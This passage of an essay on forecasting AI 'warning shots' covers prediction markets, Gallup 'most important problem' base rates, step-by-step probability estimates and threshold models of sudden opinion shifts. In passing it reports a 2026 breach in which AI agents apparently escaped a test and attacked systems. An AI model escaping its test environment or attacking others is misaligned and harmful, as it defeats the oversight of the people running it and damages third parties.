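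A narrower forecast about officials did much better. The Metaculus question *How many times will “artificial intelligence” be mentioned* (odelaney and PeterWildeford, 2024) covered White House press briefings in 2024. The combined forecast of 19 people was 20.5 mentions, and the actual count was 19. This is less impressive if 20.5 was the final forecast, because most of the briefings would already have taken place. A remark about AI and jobs also counts the same as a warning about extinction.

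In autumn 2025, forecasters at Sentinel, a group that monitors global catastrophes, gave a 1.3% chance that China and the United States would agree on regulations for AI by the end of 2026 (*EU may shoot down Russian jets next*). The incident channel and regular dialogue that the two governments announced in September 2026 fall short of regulations, so the forecast looks sound. But it was a poor guide to whether the two governments would engage on AI risk at all.

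### Did 2026 contain a warning shot?

The prediction market closest to the subject is Manifold's *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, which the alignment researcher Leo Gao wrote. Its probability was 16% in April 2025, with 67 traders, and 18% in December 2025, with 69.

The question would resolve Yes only if "some singular event" made several major AI organisations sharply change direction at the same time and put substantially more effort into alignment. More than two had to change, including at least two from a list of six: OpenAI, DeepMind, Google, Microsoft, Meta AI Research and BAAI, a Chinese research institute. The cumulative effect of several smaller events would not count. Gao's examples of a sharp change were an organisation publicly calling the event a warning shot and announcing new priorities, or suddenly shifting its research or strategy.

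One argument for Yes is that OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a warning shot and paused some training, much as in Gao's first example. Anthropic also paused some training, and Meta delayed a model. In late September, three weeks before the deadline, Google and Meta joined OpenAI in promising to work with outside auditors.

The case for No is stronger, mainly because OpenAI is the only organisation on the list that clearly changed course because of the breach. Anthropic isn't on the list. Meta's delay has no obvious connection to the breach. The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported Amodei's essay, but that is not a change of direction. September's shift also followed a breach, a resignation and an essay, which looks like the cumulative change that Gao excluded. Pausing training and hiring auditors are also not the same as putting more effort into alignment.

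Gao had already rejected a trader's suggestion that OpenAI's eight-month wait before releasing GPT-4 might count. He replied that the wait continued a gradual trend, was not caused by a single event and had not made other laboratories shift suddenly. However, he also promised to resolve ambiguous cases in the spirit of the question, so a Yes would not be absurd.

This ambiguity greatly affects the traders' score. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The traders' forecast of 18% scores 0.03, much better than that, if the man who wrote the criteria decides the answer is No, and 0.67, much worse, if he decides it is Yes.

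The alarm in Washington counts for nothing either way, because the market is only about AI organisations.

In 2021, a LessWrong contributor listed more than a dozen ways a fire alarm for AI might or might not happen. The contributor counted something as an alarm only if it made about 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, who wrote a popular book on alignment. The contributor gave a 30% chance that AI assistants would cause an alarm by behaving badly, and another 30% that several such incidents would get publicity without causing one. For malicious software that rewrites itself, the chances were 10% for an alarm and 60% for major incidents without an alarm about AI.

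The writer did not intend to defend these numbers, and no survey shows whether 90% of researchers now meet the standard. But the writer took seriously the possibility that incidents would be public and alarm some people without settling the matter, which fairly describes July and August 2026. The list also included a guess that people would blame whoever created the malicious software more than the AI. California's attorney general later similarly blamed the breach on OpenAI's culture, although OpenAI had not meant its agents to attack anyone.

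### What would move the sceptics

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked sceptics whether a warning shot would convince them of the danger, as people who hope for one often assume. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments). After eight weeks of reading and argument, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's had fallen from 25% to 20%.

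Participants also estimated how likely various events were by 2030, and how high they would put the risk if each one happened. The researchers then calculated what participants' risk estimates would be if it didn't. The table gives each group's medians. The number before the slash is the risk if the event happens, and the number after it is the risk if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk: concerned | Risk: sceptics |
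|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find dangerous abilities, such as self-replication and avoiding shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.00% / 0.10% |
| Warning shot | 17% | 3% | 32% / 22% | 0.25% / 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots, first version | 9% | 0.2% | 37% / 23% | 0.32% / 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots, second version | 5% | 0.25% | 17% / 23% | 1.30% / 0.10% |
| Rise in public concern | 5% | 5% | 25% / 21% | 0.13% / 0.12% |

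People debating warning shots often claim that the right evidence would raise sceptics' risk estimates from 0.1% to 1%. This claim comes from the top row. The figures are correct, but they are the sceptics' predictions about themselves, and no one has observed the change. The sceptics also gave that evidence only a 1% chance of appearing. If it appeared, their risk estimate would rise by 0.9 percentage points, so the expected rise was less than 0.01 percentage points (0.01 × 0.9).

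The 2026 breach does not clearly meet the condition either, because it involved agents escaping from a test, while the condition requires an evaluator to find that a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown.

"Escalating warning shots" meant two events that each killed a large number of people, with more deaths in the second. In one version of the question, the concerned group gave a higher estimate of the risk if these events happened, and in the other version it gave a lower one. Both reactions make sense, because two deadly accidents would be evidence that AI is dangerous but might also frighten governments into acting in time. With 11 people in a group, the difference could also be noise or a result of the wording.

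Six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the study, and three of them said it was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4. These three were responding to the alarm of spring 2023 before anyone could know how long it would last.

For both groups, one of the most informative events was a change of mind among people they trusted. The sceptics would learn most if other superforecasters changed their minds, and the concerned group if respected alignment researchers did. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a trusted person who changed their mind would probably have seen important new evidence. If politicians reason the same way, that would help explain why the insiders' warnings of September 2026 affected them more than the breach had.

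In *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute also tried to find better questions by having experts map events that would affect one another and the eventual risk. Superforecasters then rated how much they would learn from each answer, as a percentage of what they would learn from knowing for certain how things turned out. A question about AI causing large-scale deaths, followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.34%. One about a warning shot in which people lost administrative control to AI scored 3.55%, while the best question from existing forecasting sites scored 0.28%.

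The top question includes society's response as well as the disaster. Only four to six experts forecast on each part of the map, and outside interest was slight. Five people put the odds at 34% on Manifold's public version of the second question, *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*

### Forecasters who already knew

A market can also be accurate because some of its traders know the answer. On 20 May 2023, a Manifold user opened a market on whether another prominent letter or statement about AI risk would come out by the end of the month. Traders without inside information quickly pushed the odds down to about 10%. Then people who had seen the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, which was due on 30 May, started buying Yes.

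Some of them agreed not to push the price above 55%, so they could keep buying cheaply without giving themselves away. The center asked the market's creator to delete it, because an early leak could have spoiled the statement's launch. Manifold had no policy of deleting markets for such reasons and left it up. One of the site's best forecasters was 95% sure some traders had inside information, but still bet against a release in May and lost. Katja Grace, who had signed the statement and knew roughly when it would appear, stayed up until it was public before placing her bet.

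By the last days, the price was useful evidence that a statement was coming, but not of how much attention the statement would get. That attention was what mattered for a wake-up call, and the insiders had no special knowledge of it. Inside knowledge also helps most with planned events. Even the OpenAI staff who saw early signs of the 2026 breach would have had trouble betting on it, because they didn't understand what the signs meant.

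## How to build a forecast of a sudden shift

Most people who forecast the public's attention to AI in 2025 guessed too high, and some prediction markets had rules too vague to settle them. A forecaster can avoid both mistakes by first writing a precise rule for settling the forecast, then checking how often other issues have suddenly risen before considering AI. The two years from December 2026 to the end of 2028 are a convenient example of a forecast period.

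### Writing the rule

Resolution criteria need a source, a threshold, a duration and a deadline. For the American public, they could read:

> At least 10% of respondents name AI or computer technology in each of three consecutive Gallup surveys on the most important problem, the last of which begins by 31 December 2028. The share was 5% or lower in at least one survey during the six months before those three.

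The second sentence excludes a slow climb, which would not be a wake-up call even if it mattered a great deal. The rule refers to consecutive surveys rather than months because Gallup sometimes skips a month. It lists no survey for December 2022, for example, because November's interviews ran into early December. If Gallup adds an AI category alongside its technology one, the rule should use the larger share. People can give several answers, so adding the two shares would count some people twice.

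The 10% threshold is high enough that even a war did not meet it. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the share of respondents naming war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% in February to 5% in March and 8% in April, then fell to 3% by July, according to Gallup (2026). However, when Gallup included the war in a list of issues in October, Saad found it among voters' top priorities.

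Sampling error makes the rule even harder to satisfy. Suppose the true share stayed at exactly 10%. With 1,000 respondents and a design effect of about 1.9, the standard error is about 1.3 points. Gallup rounds its results, so 9.5% would appear as 10%, and each survey would have about a 65% chance of passing. All three would pass only about 27% of the time (0.65³). At a true share of 12%, the chance of all three passing is nearly 90%, so in practice the rule requires a true share of about 12%.

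Policymakers need a separate forecast, because in 2023 some senior officials changed their minds while the public did not. An "either one" rule would hide which group had moved. *What Washington says about AGI* found in January 2026 that roughly 20 members of Congress took AGI seriously, so the rule could be:

> At least 54 of the 535 members of Congress (10%) call for action against catastrophic AI risk in speeches or press releases, in each of two consecutive quarters ending by 31 December 2028.

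Two people who don't know the current odds should check a sample of the statements by hand. Counting statements rather than votes measures attention separately from action. The first step is to repeat the January count, because if 50 members already qualify, there is little left to forecast.

### Counting past jumps

A base rate is how often something similar has happened before. The most useful base rate here is how often any issue has gained at least 10 percentage points in Gallup's question within two months. The count has to start in 2001, when Gallup began asking every month. Gallup's *Race Relations as the Nation's Most Important Problem* describes much higher peaks before then, including 52% naming race in September 1963, but those surveys were too irregular to show how fast the share rose.

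Gallup's articles and tables give the readings on both sides of seven jumps:

| Issue | Before | After | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism, 2001 | Under 0.5% (September) | 46% (October) | 19% a year later |
| Immigration, 2014 | 5% (June) | 17% (July) | 15% in August |
| Terrorism, 2015 | 3% (November) | 16% (December) | 9% in January |
| Covid-19, spring 2020 | 13% (March) | 45% (April) | 20% in early June |
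| Race relations, 2020 | 4% (May) | 19% (early June) | 10% in August |
| Covid-19, summer 2020 | 20% (early June) | 35% (August) | 8% in June 2021 |
| Immigration, 2026 | 10% (January) | 20% (February) | 14%, 11% and 8% in the next three months |

In all seven cases, the share rose by at least 10 points between one survey and the next, so Gallup's question gives little advance notice. Gallup's *Nine Years After 9/11, Few See Terrorism as Top U.S. Problem* (2010) notes that the low reading in September 2001 came from interviews that ended on September 10, the day before the attacks.

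AI's low share doesn't rule out a jump. Five of the seven rises started from 5% or less, if Covid's first rise is traced back to the start of 2020. Competition from other problems didn't prevent these rises. Gallup (2020) reported that race relations gained 15 points in the middle of a pandemic, while mentions of the coronavirus fell by half. When terrorism rose in December 2015, the share of Americans naming any economic problem fell from 39% to 21% in a month, according to *Americans Name Terrorism as No. 1 U.S. Problem* (Riffkin, 2015). Riffkin thought people's view of the economy had hardly changed and that terrorism had temporarily taken its place in their minds.

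Few of the jumps lasted. Two that did were terrorism, which stayed above 10% for well over a year after 2001, and Covid, which did so for most of the first year of the pandemic. But the 2015 terrorism jump was over by the next survey (Riffkin, *Government, Economy Return as Most Important U.S. Problems*). Mentions of race relations fell by nearly half within two months (UPI, 2020), though they were at 11% the following June (Gallup, 2021). Immigration was still at 15% a month after its 2014 jump (The Washington Times, 2014), but Gallup's *One in Six Say Immigration Most Important U.S. Problem* (2014) described earlier immigration spikes as "fairly short-lived".

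Immigration in 2026 shows why the starting point matters. It was at 10% or higher in every survey from January to April, which would satisfy the first half of the rule, but by April it had lost nine of the ten points it gained in February. An issue that started at 1% and gained and lost the same number of points would have been at 11% in February, 5% in March and 2% in April. If every episode had started from 1%, only terrorism in 2001 and Covid would clearly have lasted three surveys, though immigration in 2014 might have too. That is two or three of the six episodes, counting Covid as one.

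The February rise also combined opposite complaints. Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* reports that mentions of immigration rose from 19% to 32% among Republicans and from 5% to 18% among Democrats. Republicans mostly talked about illegal immigration and border security, while Democrats mostly criticised the government's enforcement, after federal agents killed two US citizens in January. A jump in answers about AI could similarly come from people who fear extinction, people who hate data centres and people who think regulation is helping China. The rule would count all of them, so it could overstate concern about AI risk.

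### Which issues belong in the count

To turn the count into a probability, suppose *k* jumps occurred in *n* issue-years, where an issue-year is one issue followed for one year. If jumps arrive at a steady rate, one issue should average *kt*/*n* jumps over *t* years. The chance of no jumps is exp(−*kt*/*n*), so the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−*kt*/*n*).

Gallup's September 2026 table has 48 named categories. Following all of them from January 2001 to September 2026 gives about 1,236 issue-years (48 × 25.75), although the list has changed somewhat over time. Seven jumps in that many issue-years imply a 1.1% chance that a given issue will jump within two years.

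That is probably too low for AI, because many of the categories could hardly jump at all. No single event is likely to make a tenth of the country name taxes or "lack of respect for each other". A better comparison is with issues that a sudden, visible event could affect. Twelve of Gallup's categories seem to fit: terrorism, immigration, race relations, diseases, guns, school shootings, crime, police brutality, war in the Middle East, war in general, the environment and technology. The comparison should include issues that didn't jump, such as guns. Counting only the four issues that produced the seven jumps would raise the chance to 13%, but those issues would have been chosen because they jumped.

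Seven is also a minimum. Gallup's articles mention about a dozen other peaks without giving the readings just before them. Terrorism reached 19% after the Madrid bombings of 2004 and 17% after the London bombings of 2005, for instance, and immigration reached 22% in July 2018 (Gallup) and 28% in February 2024. Anyone making this forecast in earnest should get the full monthly history from Gallup's subscription database. Until then, the answer depends heavily on what the forecaster includes:

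| What the forecaster counts | Jumps | Issue-years | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 categories | 7 | 1,236 | 1.1% |
| All 48, if the other peaks qualify | 19 | 1,236 | 3.0% |
| The 12 event-driven issues | 7 | 309 | 4.4% |
| The 12, if their other peaks qualify | 16 | 309 | 9.8% |
| The 12, but only jumps by issues new to the list | 2 | 309 | 1.3% |

The last row is there because issues that have jumped before tend to jump again. By mid-2019, immigration had topped Gallup's list four times in five years (Gallup 2019). Frank Newport, a Gallup scientist, calls race a "latent concern" that stays in the background until an event brings it forward. AI may be a latent concern too, given how many people say they worry about it, but it has no record of jumping. Terrorism and Covid, the two issues that jumped without such a record, did so because of events that each killed thousands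 of Americans.

Which shifts count also depends on the 10-point cut-off. Inflation just misses it, with a gain of nine points between January and March 2022. The Middle East war also just misses, with a gain of about eight, but that result depends on how Gallup sorts the answers. Mentions of war in general rose from 1% to 5% over the same two months. Together the two categories rose from about 1% to 13%, though anyone who gave both answers is counted twice in that total.

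The 12 event-driven issues are the most sensible comparison, and they imply a 4% to 10% chance of a jump. If about 40% of jumps last long enough, the chance of meeting the whole rule is roughly 2% to 4%.

### Breaking the event into steps

A base rate leaves out everything particular to AI. Another approach is to imagine a trigger, such as a harmful accident or an insider's warning, and estimate the chance of each step between it and a lasting shift. These values are purely illustrative:

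- The chance that most people notice the trigger is 0.8.
- If they notice it, the chance that they blame AI itself, rather than a hacker or a careless company, is 0.5.
- If they blame AI, the chance that the share naming it reaches 10% is 0.5.
- If it reaches 10%, the chance that it stays there for three surveys is 0.4.

Multiplying these gives 0.08 per trigger. With three independent triggers before the deadline, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.92³, or about 0.22.

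The multiplication works only if each value assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. People often estimate each step for a typical incident instead, which can give a badly wrong answer because incidents differ and the steps tend to succeed together. Suppose half of all triggers are severe, with values of 1.0, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7, and half are mild, with values of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.08. But all four steps happen for 39% of severe triggers and less than 1% of mild ones, so the average chance per trigger is about 0.20.

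Some triggers would score high on one step and low on another. Everybody would notice a pandemic that someone had started with a chatbot's help, but the pathogen might show no sign of AI, so the value for blame would have to be very low, however many people died.

Triggers can also depend on one another. If all three would succeed or fail together, perhaps because the outcome depends on whether the president dismisses them, the chance with three triggers is the same as with one, 0.08. The true figure is probably between 0.08 and 0.22.

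Habituation also lowers the total. If the chance of noticing falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and then 0.4 as people get used to AI incidents, the three triggers have chances of 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04, and the total drops to about 0.17. Sensitisation would raise it. If each incident made the next more alarming, so that the chances were 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, the total would be 0.32.

The record offers some support for both. Gallup found that 10% named guns in May 1999, a month after the shooting at Columbine High School, in which 13 victims died. After the 2012 shooting at an elementary school in Newtown, which killed 20 children, the peak was only 7%. That looks like habituation, though about 60% of Americans were naming economic problems in early 2013. By contrast, the share naming terrorism reached 8% in February 2015, after the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and the killing of Western hostages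 (Gallup), and 16% that December. Riffkin suggested that two major attacks close together, when Americans were already worried about the Islamic State, had put them on edge.

The steps give a far higher answer than the base rate, and the two methods can't both be right. For three independent triggers to produce the base rate of 4%, each would need a chance of only about 1.4%. Recent events barely help to choose between the two estimates. The Hugging Face breach did not make AI a leading concern, but the probability of that outcome was 92% under the higher estimate and 99% under the lower.

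The base rate deserves more trust because it comes from surveys, while the step values are invented. It should be raised a little because AI systems are improving fast, incidents have become frequent and a presidential election falls before the deadline. A forecast of 5% to 10% for the public seems defensible. Forecasting 22% would require evidence that the steps are that likely. Both forecasts are far below the probability implied by Metaculus forecasters in July 2026, when their central estimate for a single reading in January 2028 was 11.7%.

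A sudden shift is more likely among policymakers. If 2023 and 2026 both count, there have been two in about 12 years, and the same formula gives a 28% chance of another within two years. That estimate rests on only two cases, and both may have involved far fewer people than the 54 members the rule requires. Still, a 25% forecast would be easier to defend for Congress than for the public.

### Why nobody can name the month

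In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people deciding whether to riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

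If only the person with a threshold of 1 changed, to a threshold of 2, the person with a threshold of 0 would still break the window, but nobody would follow and the riot would have one participant. The two crowds' average thresholds are 49.5 and 49.51, a difference that no survey could detect. Yet a newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as peaceful citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

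This crowd is unusually fragile because it has exactly one person at each threshold. In a large population, many people share each threshold, so replacing one of them rarely matters. But Granovetter found a similar effect that doesn't depend on any individual. If thresholds in a crowd of 100 follow a bell curve with an average of 25, the riot settles at no more than about six people as long as the spread (the standard deviation) stays below roughly 12. Once the spread passes that point, almost everybody joins. A gradual change in opinion can have little visible effect for a long time and then a large one.

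Timur Kuran, who helped develop the idea of availability cascades, used similar reasoning to explain why revolutions surprise people. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he argued that people under a dictatorship hide their opposition while few others show theirs, so neither the government nor its opponents know how widespread it is. When a few people speak out, others can do so more safely, and a regime that looked stable can collapse within weeks. Kuran cites a survey of East Germans taken soon after their 1989 revolution, in which 76% said it had completely surprised them and 5% said they had expected it. Afterwards the collapse looks inevitable, partly because people who had kept quiet now have good reason to say they were always against the regime.

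Both models fit AI companies and politicians better than they fit the general public. An engineer or senator who speaks out early risks looking foolish or losing allies, and the risk falls as others join. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks spoke up on the night that Jacob Coxon resigned, and their chief executive followed four days later. Few people outside the companies could have known how close they were to speaking up. The models fit the public less well because people answering Gallup's question don't see what other respondents say, and because most Americans already tell pollsters that AI worries them, so they have little to hide. A cascade among prominent people can still affect Gallup's numbers indirectly, by filling the news.

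The models show why dates are so hard to predict, but a forecaster may still be able to say when the risk is high. The US Geological Survey doesn't know when the next large earthquake will strike the San Francisco Bay region, but its estimate of a 72% chance of at least one of magnitude 6.7 or more between 2014 and 2043 is enough to decide how strong a bridge should be.

Political upheaval can be forecast in a similar way. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Jack Goldstone and colleagues distinguished countries heading for civil war or collapse from those that stayed stable, two years ahead and with over 80% accuracy. Their model used a few facts about each country, such as its type of government and infant mortality. Because such crises are rare, a model this accurate can still produce mostly false alarms. If 3% of countries were heading for a crisis, and the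 model flagged 80% of them and 20% of the rest, only about 11% of the flagged countries would have one. But knowing that a country's risk is 11% rather than 3% is useful, even if nobody can say which month the crisis will begin.

The weakness of this reply is that Goldstone could check his model against many countries and decades, whereas AI has only one history. A forecaster can partly make up for this by making the same kind of forecast every month for all 12 event-driven issues. If attention jumps in about one in 20 of the cases given a 5% chance, the method deserves some trust when applied to AI.

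### What to watch

How much a new piece of evidence should change the forecast depends on how much more often it appears before a shift than at other times. If a sign appears before 60% of shifts and in 10% of quiet periods, seeing it multiplies the odds of a shift by six, so a forecast of 5% (odds of 1 to 19) rises to about 24%. A sign that is nearly as common in quiet periods as before shifts should hardly change the forecast, however alarming it looks.

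Leading indicators change before a shift, coincident indicators during it, and lagging indicators afterwards. The job figure below comes from Saad. The cut-offs are judgements that a forecaster should set in advance and revise once there is a record to test them against. Lagging indicators can't predict the first rise, but they can help show whether it will last.

| Type | Indicator and latest reading | Raises the forecast | Lowers it |
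|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | Harm from AI agents (Hugging Face breach, July 2026: nobody hurt) | Deaths or a week without a basic service, with AI's role confirmed within days | Several well-publicised incidents with no change in Gallup's figure |
| Leading | Insiders' warnings (September 2026: backed by serving staff) | Leaders of two or more companies confirm a new warning | Colleagues dispute it, or the story disappears within a week |
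| Leading | Workers who worry technology could make their job obsolete (27%) | 35% or more at the next annual survey | 20% or less |
| Leading | Americans who agree with neither party on AI (51%) | Under 40%, with the parties taking clear sides | Still above 50% in mid-2028 |
| Coincident | Share naming technology to Gallup (1% in September 2026) | 3% or more in any survey | Under 0.5% in six surveys running |
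| Coincident | Searches about AI takeover, measured on a fixed scale | Still at half their peak after a month | Back to the old level within two weeks |
| Coincident | Members of Congress who take AGI seriously (about 20 in January 2026) | 40 or more in a repeat count | 25 or fewer, despite the alarm of September |
| Lagging | Laws and budgets for testing dangerous models | A law passes and members keep proposing stronger ones | A law passes and the hearings stop |
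| Lagging | Lawsuits and fines over AI incidents | Trials reveal new evidence and renew coverage | Companies settle and the records stay sealed |
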